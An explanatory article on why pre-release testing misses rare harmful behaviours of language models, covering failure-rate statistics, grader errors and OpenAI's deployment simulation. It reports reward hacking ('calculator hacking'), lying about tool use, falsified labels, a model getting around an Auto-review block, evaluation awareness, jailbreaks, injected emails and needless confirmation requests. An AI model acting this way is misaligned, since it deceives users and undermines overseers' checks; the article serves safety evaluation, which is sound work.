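# Rare Harmful AI Behaviours That Testing Before Release Misses

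## How a model can pass its tests and still fail after release

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a vast body of text to produce text, one piece at a time, in reply to what a user types. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Companies also use them as agents, which work through a task in many steps, opening files, running commands and sending messages. Before releasing a new model, developers give it questions and tasks and count how often it behaves harmfully. A count of zero is good news, but it covers only the questions and tasks the testers chose and the responses the model happened to give during testing.

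Test sets are tiny next to real use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts a typical test set at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions every day. ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, when it had some 700 million weekly users (United Nations University, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*). By December 2026 it had more than 1.2 billion weekly users (Mint, *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*), so if people still write to it as often as they did in 2025, it now receives more than 4 billion messages a day. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) reports usage of more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a month, about seven times the figure a year earlier.

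A model that does something harmful once in every million messages has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing it during a test of 1,000 messages. If it handles 2.5 billion messages a day after release, it would behave this way about 2,500 times a day.

Here, a failure is an output or action that shows the harmful behaviour under study. The failure rate is the share of interactions from a stated population that end in a failure. The population matters because one failure per million ordinary ChatGPT messages is a very different finding from one per million messages from people trying to break the model.

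### The same question, asked again

At every step, a language model computes a probability for each token that could come next, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Asking the same question again can therefore produce a different answer. Usually only the wording changes. Occasionally, an unlikely token early on (such as "Sure" where the model nearly always begins with a refusal) changes the whole answer, because every later token depends on the ones before it. So a model can answer the same question safely 9,999 times and harmfully once, without any change to the model or the question.

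Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that the model fails when it answers that query once. A rollout is one complete run of the model, whether a single reply or a long agent task. The obvious way to estimate an elicitation probability is to take many rollouts of the same query and calculate the fraction that fail.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that most safety evaluations draw only one or a few outputs for each input, while for some queries harmful answers appear only after 10,000 or more samples. Some testers also turn off random sampling, so that the model always picks its most probable token. This makes results repeatable but hides every other answer the model might have given.

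Small probabilities add up over many queries. Write p(x) for the elicitation probability of query x. If a deployed model answers n queries once each, the probability of at least one failure, which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk, is

1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × (1 − p(x₂)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ)).

If every query has the same elicitation probability ε, the probability of at least one failure in n queries is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a million and n at one million, the expected number of failures is nε = 1, and the probability of at least one is about 63%. Angell and colleagues use the same numbers in a footnote but approximate the probability as nε, which gives 1. This approximation is accurate only when nε is well below 1. Their argument still holds despite this error, because at a million queries a day the probability reaches 95% by the end of the third day.

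### Odd inputs and unlucky outputs

A model can have a low failure rate because it always fails on a rare kind of input, or because it very rarely fails on ordinary inputs. For example, users may ask a coding agent many times a day to delete the temporary files in a project folder. The agent might delete the parent folder every time the project folder's name begins with a space, which happens once in a million requests. Or it might nearly always handle ordinary folder names correctly, but write the wrong path once in a million attempts and delete the same files.

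The failure rate is the average elicitation probability over all requests, and it is one in a million in both cases. With the odd folder names, one request in a million has an elicitation probability of 1 and the rest have 0, whereas with the unlucky paths, every request has a probability of one in a million.

The two failures need very different tests. A tester who runs one ordinary request several million times will probably see the wrong path but never the trouble with spaces. A tester who thinks of trying strange folder names will find the trouble with spaces at the first attempt but learn almost nothing about the wrong path. Running each request once, with requests drawn at random from real use, is equally unlikely to reveal either problem.

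The difference also matters after release. A user who hits the odd folder name will see the same failure on every retry, and an engineer who hears about it can reproduce and fix it. A failure caused by unlucky sampling may never recur for that user, and the engineer may conclude that nothing was wrong. But someone who wants a harmful answer mostly just has to keep trying. If a forbidden question has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, then 10,000 attempts have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

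Angell and colleagues describe the distribution of inputs and the distribution of outputs as two axes of safety evaluation, and argue that existing work has concentrated on inputs. Failures in real models seem to depend on both. Jones and colleagues found that many queries have a small but non-zero chance of producing a harmful behaviour, and that much of the risk often comes from the few queries where that chance is highest.

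### Per message, per task or per person

A failure rate can change by orders of magnitude depending on whether it is measured per message, per user or in some other unit. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in about 0.01% of messages and among about 0.07% of users active in a given week. The second figure is seven times the first, though both describe the same traffic. They measure signs in users' own messages rather than model failures, but the choice of unit affects failure rates in the same way.

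Converting a share of messages into a share of users takes care. The mid-2025 usage figures work out at roughly 25 messages per user per week. If the signs were spread evenly across all messages, 0.01% of messages would mean about 0.25% of users each week. OpenAI estimated less than a third of that, so the signs must cluster, with fewer people each sending several such messages. The inputs are rounded and may not come from the same months, but rounding alone does not explain a gap that large.

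For agents the conversion runs from actions to tasks. If each action fails with probability p, and the actions fail independently of one another, a task of k actions contains at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is close to kp when kp is small.

An agent that fails in one of every million actions will fail in about one of every 10,000 tasks if each task takes 100 actions. Someone who gives it ten tasks every working day, or 2,500 a year, has about a 22% chance of encountering at least one failure in that year.

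Independence is a strong assumption. If failures cluster in the same few tasks, fewer tasks are affected, and kp is an upper limit on the failure rate per task. This limit holds only if p is an average over the actions in real tasks. If testers measured p on isolated actions, the true rate per task can be higher than kp, because one early mistake may make the next more likely.

Rates are also commonly given per conversation. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns* draws on 1.5 million conversations with Claude and looks for cases where the AI's influence may have compromised the user's own judgement. It found the potential for severe cases in roughly one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 conversations, depending on the domain. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows how users develop emotional dependency on Claude* puts the corresponding figure at about 76,000 conversations a day at the scale of ChatGPT,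 which then had 800 million weekly users.

### Why a test misses a failure

Somebody has to decide which outputs count as failures. In a test that is the job of the grader: a model, program or person that labels each output as a failure or not. After release a monitor does similar work, examining the live model's activity for failures. The share of real failures that a grader or monitor flags is its sensitivity. Leaving false alarms aside, the number of failures that a test can expect to find is

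number of samples × failure rate on the test's inputs × sensitivity of the grader.

A clean result means that this product was small or that the testers were lucky. The product can be small because the model is safe, or because the test has any of three faults, each of which needs a different remedy.

A test may miss a rare behaviour because it has too few samples, even when its inputs match real use perfectly and its grader makes no mistakes. Jones and colleagues assume this match so that they can study the effect of scale alone. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* gives the example of a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's safety training, that fails thousands of times in testing and then works after about a million attempts in real use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes the same limit as a loss of statistical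 resolution, meaning that below some rate, direct testing cannot distinguish a rare behaviour from an absent one. Statistical methods can give an exact limit on the failure rate that a clean test leaves open.

The samples may also be unlike real use. In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) note that developers build many tests from handwritten, synthetic or adversarial prompts, chosen because they are likely to cause trouble. Such prompts are useful for finding weaknesses but poor for measuring how common they are. In its *Addendum to GPT-5 system card*, OpenAI warns that the error rates on its deliberately hard mental-health tests are "not representative of average production traffic". Hard prompts probably overstate the average error rate, but a test set built around known weaknesses may contain nothing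 that triggers a new one.

Models can also recognise a test as a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave better as a result. A trial with early users brings the inputs closer to real ones, as Jones and colleagues observe, but people's use of a model changes over time, and so may the tools and instructions around it. Adding more test prompts of the same kind solves neither problem, because it only makes the estimate of the failure rate under test conditions more precise.

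Finally, the failure may occur during the test without the grader recognising it. If testers know that the grader catches half of the failures, they can correct for this by doubling the count. The problem is much worse when nobody has thought of the failure. A grader instructed to look for dangerous chemistry will pass a reply in which the model lies about having run a calculation, so the count of such lies stays at zero however many samples the testers take.

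OpenAI's GPT-5.1 showed a new form of reward hacking, which means scoring well in training in ways the designers did not intend. OpenAI calls this form "calculator hacking". Williams and colleagues show in a retrospective analysis that an open-ended audit of simulated conversations would have revealed it before release. Their method replays real past conversations with the unreleased model. They argue that this largely reduces the problem of coverage to having enough samples and a sensitive enough audit. They caution that their published rates come from fixed graders, which they have validated but which may be imperfect.

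### Decisions that need a number

In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal testing. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation, and on how it reported its work back to the user. To cover rare behaviour, a bar like that has to include a failure rate, in a stated unit, on tasks resembling the ones that users will set. The expected number of failures per day may be enough if each failure is mild, but if a single one would be a catastrophe, the developer needs the probability of even one over the whole deployment.

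Teams that monitor a released model also need an estimate of its failure rate, because the rate determines how much activity they have to examine. Suppose one in a million messages contains a failure and the monitor detects every failure it examines. A random 1% of 2.5 billion daily messages would then contain about 25 failures. A team that reads 10,000 messages a day would take 100 days, on average, to find its first failure.

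The most important decision for agents is which affordances to grant. An affordance is something an agent is able and permitted to do, such as sending email, deleting files or moving money. A failure in one task out of 10,000 may be tolerable when the agent drafts letters that a person reads before sending, but not when it can delete a company's backups. The developer therefore has to consider both the failure rate and the harm a failure would do. Even without a good estimate of the rate, the developer can reduce the harm without changing the model, by requiring a person's approval or by leaving the affordance out.

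## What a test with no failures proves

A test with no failures cannot show that a model never fails, but it does limit how high the failure rate can be. Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial. Suppose also that the n trials are independent, that their inputs resemble real use and that the grader makes no mistakes. Each trial is clean with probability 1 − p, so all n are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the luckier the testers must have been to see nothing. The upper bound is the value of p at which a clean test would have had only a 5% chance:

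(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. The exact answer, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is always slightly lower. The rule has long been known in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to doctors for samples of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done an operation 100 times without a particular complication can conclude only that the risk is probably below 3%.

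A language model that completes 3,000 trials without a failure may still have a failure rate of one in 1,000. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. If a model fails once in a million trials, a test of 5,000 trials has only a 0.5% chance of showing it, so testers would almost certainly get the same result whether or not the failure exists.

If a failure occurs on average once in a million trials, a test of a million trials has a 37% chance of missing it. With three million trials, the expected number of failures is three and the chance of seeing none falls to 5%, which is why the rule of three uses three.

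The 5% is the chance that a model with a failure rate exactly at the bound would pass all n tests. If testers will accept only a 1% chance, the bound rises from 3/n to 4.6/n.

The same reasoning applies when the test finds failures. The exact binomial bound is the failure rate p at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing that many failures or fewer. The bound is about 4.7/n for one failure in n trials and about 6.3/n for two.

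The usual error bars on test scores are misleading when a test finds no failures. They use the central limit theorem (CLT), which approximates the average of many trials with a bell curve, and their width is a multiple of √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the observed failure rate and n is the number of trials. With no failures, r is 0 and the error bar has no width, so a model looks perfect after ten trials. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such error bars for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. For rare failures, even a million trials can be too few, because the precision depends on how many failures the testers have seen. Estimating a failure rate to within about 20% takes around 100 failures. If the rate is one in a million, that means around 100 million trials, over thirty times as many as it takes to rule the rate out.

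### Zeros in published safety tests

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, warn that "zero is not a rate". They had a small open model, Qwen3-8B, write code to compare two secret tokens without its running time revealing anything about them. The model fails if it writes a plain equality test. They trained the model further to make this failure rarer, but 2,000 rollouts typically showed no failures either before or after. The upper bound on the failure rate was 0.15% in both cases, so those rollouts could not show whether the training had helped. Separating the two rates by direct sampling took a few hundred thousand rollouts.

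Developers publish many test results with no failures. Reichherzer and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini, trained not to scheme, produced no misgrading in 2,800 rollouts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes that model's safety tests, contains several more such results, some for "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. The bounds below assume independent trials and a perfect grader.

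| What the testers looked for | Trials without a failure | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Misgrading by o4-mini | 2,800 rollouts | 1 in 930 |
| Astra acting on a broader misaligned plan in simulated coding work | 54,218 tasks | 1 in 18,000 |
| Astra falsifying data after an explanation of the harm | 20,000 runs | 1 in 6,700 |
| Dots acting on misleading hints | 151 tasks | 1 in 51 |
| Dots ignoring an explicit change of permission | 17 cases | 1 in 6 |

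OpenAI gives the rate for the misleading hints as 0.00%. A test of 151 tasks is too small to justify two decimal places, since the true rate could be 2%.

Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra before release, carried out the 20,000 runs. Apollo also ran the task 10,000 times without explaining the harm, and Astra falsified labels in 17 of those runs. At that rate, 20,000 runs would have produced about 34 failures rather than none, so the explanation almost certainly changed what the model did. A test with no failures can therefore be good evidence that one condition is safer than another, even when it is little evidence of how safe either one is. Apollo still regards the low rates as weak evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because the model often mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested.

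The card's text reports other zeros without giving the number of trials. One test begins just after Auto-review, a second model that checks risky commands, has blocked an action Astra attempted. Astra never tried to get round the block. The older GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a gap in the set-up in 0.3% of its rollouts. It must have had at least 286 rollouts, because even one failure in fewer would round to more than 0.3%. If Astra had as many, the upper bound on its failure rate is at most about 1%.

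A table of results from simulated office tasks shows that a 0.0% failure rate can be weak evidence that a model doesn't fail. Astra disrupted a service in 0.0% of cases when it had no special instructions, and in 0.3% when it had a policy listing the actions that need the user's approval. It would be odd if a policy meant to make the agent more careful had made it worse. If the 0.3% was one failure in about 300 tasks, a model with that failure rate would still show no failures in 37% of such tests, so the policy may have changed nothing. Some failures may also have occurred when the reported rate is 0.0%, because any rate below 0.05% rounds to it.

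### Many answers to a few prompts

The rule of three applies to independent trials, and testers often have fewer of these than they think. Suppose they write 100 prompts and run each one 50 times, for 5,000 rollouts. If some prompts are much more dangerous than others, the fiftieth answer to a harmless prompt adds almost no information to the first 49.

Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ, between answers to the same prompt. For rare failures it has a simple meaning: if one answer to a prompt fails, ρ is roughly the chance that another answer to that prompt also fails. With m answers to each prompt and N answers in total, the test is worth about

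N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent trials. With ρ at 0.2, the 5,000 rollouts are worth 5,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.2), or about 460. The upper bound rises from one in 1,700 to one in 155.

Running the same prompts more often barely helps. At this correlation, 100 prompts are equivalent to at most 500 independent trials, however many times each is answered, whereas 5,000 different prompts answered once each would be equivalent to 5,000. The formula is an approximation designed for averages, but it slightly understates the evidence from a test with no failures. The least favourable mixture of prompts with a correlation of 0.2 is equivalent to a little under 500 trials, and other mixtures are equivalent to more.

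Testers cannot measure ρ from a test in which nothing failed. They have to use the value for a similar failure that is common enough to study, or assume the worst and count each prompt as one trial. The worst case is plausible. Angell and colleagues asked five models each of 313 harmful questions 10,000 times. Microsoft's Phi-4 gave at least one harmful answer to 27% of the questions and none to the other 73%. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions, while its most probable answer was harmful for 1.6%.

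Agent tests can have the same weakness. OpenAI sent its dots 16,600 malicious emails, written by another model to trick them into leaking data or diverting payments, and none succeeded. If each email were an independent trial, the upper bound on the success rate would be one in 5,500 per email. But the emails arrived in just 100 rollouts, each with 166 attacks among 334 harmless messages, and an agent that has spotted one attack may be more suspicious of the next. Counting whole rollouts is safer. It gives an upper bound of 3% on the chance that an inbox like these contains at least one successful attack, however the successes cluster.

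Engineers who assess conventional software face the same difficulty. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined the safety-protection system of a nuclear power plant. They found that assuming that tests are statistically independent can make an assessment "extremely optimistic", because software with an unacceptable failure rate can still be very likely to complete a long test without failing. They propose putting a number on any doubts about independence and including it in the calculation.

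### Mistakes by the grader

If the grader catches a fraction s of failures, a trial with failure probability p produces a visible failure with probability ps, and the upper bound on p after n clean trials rises from 3/n to 3/(ns). After 3,000 clean trials, the bound is one in 1,000 with a perfect grader and one in 500 with a grader that catches half of all failures.

Testers usually estimate s by giving the grader known failures. This is another small test, so the estimate is itself uncertain. To measure how often Auto-review rejects forbidden actions, OpenAI had Astra edit real transcripts so that an action became forbidden, and made 30 examples for each category of harm. Even a perfect score on 30 examples would be consistent with a miss rate of almost 10%. The real miss rate could be higher still if planted failures are easier to spot than the ones a model produces by itself.

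False alarms cause a different problem. If the false-positive rate is f, the share of trials that the grader flags is

q = sp + f(1 − p), and therefore p = (q − f)/(s − f).

In principle, the testers can recover the failure rate p by subtracting the expected false alarms. But with a false-positive rate f of 0.1%, a million harmless interactions produce about 1,000 false alarms, and a one-in-a-million failure adds about one more. The number of false alarms varies by about 30 from test to test by chance. The testers would also need to know f very precisely, since a 10% error in f shifts the expected count by 100.

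So somebody has to read the flagged cases, about 1,000 for each real failure. OpenAI did this in two tests of Astra under different time limits. The grader flagged one sample in each test, and a manual review found that both were false alarms. Reviewing flagged cases can only lower the failure count, because any failure the grader missed is among the samples that passed. A reviewer who reads a random selection of those will almost never find it. Monitors that scan live traffic after release have the same problem with far more messages.

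### What prior evidence can add

Testers need a Bayesian calculation to find the probability that the failure rate is below some value, because the upper bound does not give it. The calculation starts from a prior, which is a distribution describing what they believed about the rate before the test, and updates it with the results.

A convenient prior gives each possible rate p a weight proportional to (1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹, where the testers choose b. With b = 1, every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, and larger values of b favour lower rates. A clean test of n trials multiplies these weights by (1 − p)ⁿ. The rate is then below about 3/(n + b) with 95% probability. With b = 1, this is practically the rule of three, and a larger b has the same effect as b − 1 extra clean trials. To claim a rate below one in a million after 3,000 clean trials, testers therefore need a prior equivalent to about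 2,997,000 more clean trials.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, made this argument for software that runs continuously. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the observer had no earlier information, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

A system that has run without failure has an even chance of failing before it has run for as long again. Testers would therefore have to observe a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of another billion. Likewise, if a language model completes 3,000 trials without a failure and there is no other information about it, there is about a 50% chance of at least one failure in the next 3,000.

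"No information" is hard to define. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for assuming as little as possible, gives a bound of about 1.9/n instead of 3/n. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, object to such priors partly because they conflict with one another, and recommend using all the available information: "It is better to be candid than conservative". *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that cautious bounds can also mislead when people combine them. Suppose testers check the same 3,000 rollouts for ten kinds of failure and find none. The rule of three gives a bound of one in 1,000 for each kind, and the ten bounds add up to one in 100. But the rollouts contained no failure of any kind, so the rule also applies directly to the total and gives one in 1,000.

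Prior evidence can justify a tighter bound when it concerns the same failure and did not come from the test itself. The obvious candidate is a clean record for an earlier version of the model. Those earlier trials would count in full only if the new version were identical, which it never is. Further training can change behaviour that nobody meant to change, so testers have to discount the old trials by an amount that is largely guesswork. Littlewood and Strigini found the same gap in software engineering, which had no convincing measure of how similar two products are. A record of success with the same development method does not help much either. After n successes in n projects, and with no other information, the chance that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so ten successes in a row still leave a one-in-twelve chance that the next project fails.

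Evidence that a failure is impossible is much stronger than a test with no failures. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) distinguishes the probability that a program is perfect from the rate at which an imperfect one fails, and notes that proofs and careful design are evidence of perfection. A language model gives some probability to almost any text, so evidence that a failure is impossible mostly has to come from the controls around the model. If someone has verified that an agent has no means of sending email, even a large number of email tests would add little.

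Prior evidence can also raise the bound. Suppose a model fails on its 1,000th trial, the developer retrains it, and 3,000 clean trials follow. Counting only those 3,000 trials gives a bound of one in 1,000. Counting all 4,000 trials and the one failure, as though the retraining had achieved nothing, raises the bound to about one in 840. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright in favour of the second approach as the more conservative way to decide how much more testing a repaired program needs. A repair may fail or introduce a new fault.

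### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers met these limits long before language models existed. The best-known requirement in civil aviation is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test a similar requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1,141,550 years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years.

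Fixing the faults that testing finds still leaves rare ones, because the common faults turn up first. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

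Butler and Finelli were equally sceptical of a popular shortcut, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are difficult, and several programmers handle them wrongly in the same way. The same caution applies when a second model reviews an AI agent's actions. If the agent does something harmful in one task out of 1,000 and the reviewer misses one harmful action in 1,000, harm gets past both in one task out of a million only if the reviewer is no worse than usual at the cases the agent got wrong.

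*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, does the calculation for self-driving cars. About 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Testers could instead count injuries, which are more common. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive only 3.9 million miles without an injury to show with the same confidence that its injury rate was no higher. However, a car could cause fewer injuries than human drivers and still cause more deaths.

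Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that they had set no fixed limit on the failure rates that testers can demonstrate, and that what testers can show depends on the system and on how much testing they can do. They were responding to engineers who took the 1993 papers to mean that nobody can ever demonstrate a failure rate below one in 10,000 or one in 100,000. Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) likewise argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Butler and Finelli had themselves noted an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but run quickly in a test. A system that handles one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, would need only 1.32 years of testing.

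Short chatbot replies are close to this exception. If a reply takes ten seconds, 1,000 copies of a model can produce 3 million of them in a little over eight hours. Long agent tasks are not close to it, because 3 million day-long tasks would take one copy about 8,200 years, or 10,000 copies 300 days.

Littlewood and Strigini observed that once computers could simulate very long tests, the main doubt became whether testers could trust the test equipment and the procedure that decides whether each output is correct. Likewise, testing three million chatbot replies is of little use if the grader cannot recognise the failure.

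British nuclear regulators dealt with the problem by limiting how much anyone could rely on software. Under their guidelines, as Littlewood and Strigini reported in 1993, no safety case could rely on critical software failing less than once in 10,000 demands, however well the software had done in tests. A plant that needed greater safety had to get it from separate protection systems.

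## Replaying real conversations with an unreleased model

A test's failure count indicates how often a model will fail in real use only if the test's inputs resemble real ones. An unreleased model has no users yet, so OpenAI uses conversations from the model it is about to replace. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages, has the new model write the next reply, and counts the failures. Williams and colleagues call this five-step method deployment simulation.

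1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and deletes the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those in the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of failure that nobody has listed yet.
4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, writes a grader for each kind on the list and then freezes the graders. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast of that failure's rate after release.
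5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecasts.

The simulation stops after one reply from the new model, so it leaves out how the user would have responded. Williams and colleagues simulated longer exchanges in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

Freezing the graders prevents the developer from adjusting them later to make the forecasts look good. But the same graders label both the simulated and the real replies, so their mistakes mostly cancel out when the two are compared. If a grader misses half of all failures in both sets, the forecast can look perfect while the true rate is twice as high. The accuracy figures from these studies therefore measure how well OpenAI predicted what its graders would flag.

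### Four releases and 20 kinds of failure

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four models were "Thinking" versions, which reason in text before they reply. The graders looked for 20 kinds of failure. Eleven involved harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others involved dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search.

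The conversations came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts on the Enterprise plan and conversations with attached files, so they don't represent everything people do with ChatGPT. People who choose a temporary chat, for example, may well ask for different things.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered revised forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use. The team reports the revised forecasts. Nobody on the team looked at the GPT-5.4 results until the day after registering them.

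### How close the forecasts came

The team measured error by dividing the larger of the forecast and the real rate by the smaller. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 across the releases. If the real rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast was about 6.7 or 15 in 100,000.

The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, as failures per 100,000 replies.

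| Kind of failure | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

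The rate of lying about tools tripled between the two models, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. Overall, however, the simulation was no better than assuming every rate would stay the same. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the number of failures the graders later found. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but its average score was slightly worse. If neither method had any advantage, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about 66% of the time (p = 0.66).

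The revised forecasts had looked better at first, with a p-value of 0.20, partly because of a copying error. The team had registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 in 100,000 when it was 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look much worse than it was. The median error, calculated from the published GPT-5.4 rates, is about 1.5 for both the simulation and the assumption of no change.

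Assuming that failure rates won't change is hard to beat because many barely moved, and because the old rates come from the real product and are free of simulation errors. Of the nine kinds of failure whose rates changed by a factor of less than 1.5, the simulation came closer to the new rate than that assumption for only three. Of the 11 with larger changes, it came closer for eight. A developer can't know which rates changed a lot until after release. However, a simulation can reveal new problems, which assuming no change can never do.

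For that purpose, the direction of a change matters more than the exact rate. OpenAI's existing tests include difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models had failed. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with these prompts on nine kinds of harmful content across three successive changes of model. Thirteen of the 27 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction for 12 of the 13, and the difficult prompts for seven. In the remaining case, the simulation predicted that forbidden sexual content would fall with GPT-5.2, but the rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the difficult prompts nine times, so neither did much better than chance.

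The simulation's lead on the large changes is less impressive than it looks, because three of the 13 were changes in extremist content. The difficult prompts had produced no extremist content from any of the models, so they predicted no change and were marked wrong each time. The simulation got all three right, but on very little evidence. For GPT-5.4, for example, it forecast a rise from 0.8 to 1.3 in 100,000, which in a sample of about 200,000 replies is roughly the difference between one flagged reply and two. Without extremism, the simulation got nine out of ten right and the difficult prompts got seven.

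The team also converted the results on difficult prompts into forecasts of GPT-5.4's actual failure rates. The simulation's forecasts were more accurate than these for six of nine kinds of harmful content (p = 0.047). The team does not treat this result as confirmation because it corrected an error in the forecasts from difficult prompts after seeing the outcome.

### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web-browsing tool as a calculator and then behaves as though it had searched the web. The answer may be correct, but the user is misled about where it came from.

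The retrospective audit found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1's simulated replies, but Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence that their audit works, since it rests on one fairly common behaviour. Calculator hacking was also the only new kind of misaligned behaviour they knew of in ChatGPT over the whole period, so they had no other new behaviour to test the audit on.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A developer who trusted the simulation would have concluded that calculator hacking had almost disappeared since GPT-5.2, when it had tripled. Assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of only about 3. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

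### Unfaithful simulations and changed conversations

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because people start having different conversations once the new model is out. To separate these causes, the team ran a simulation after release in which GPT-5.4 replied to openings from its own real conversations.

Write s(5.2) for GPT-5.4's simulated failure rate on openings from GPT-5.2 conversations, s(5.4) for its simulated rate on openings from its own conversations, and r for its real rate. The forecast was s(5.2), and

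s(5.2)/r = [s(5.4)/r] × [s(5.2)/s(5.4)].

In the first bracket, the model and the conversations are the same, so any difference from 1 comes from the environment, or from chance when failures are few. In the second, the model and the environment are the same and only the conversations differ. The two errors can offset each other, for instance if the environment halves the rate and the older conversations double it.

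The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was a difference, since fixed, between the software it used to generate replies and the software behind ChatGPT. Changes in conversations caused less error, but the models were successive versions of one chatbot, and a major new feature could change users' requests much more.

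The team also found that, for a typical kind of failure, the rate varied more from week to week while one model was in use than between that model and the next. Changes to the instructions that models receive in ChatGPT may explain some of this. The team had drawn its openings from a long period, and now thinks the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

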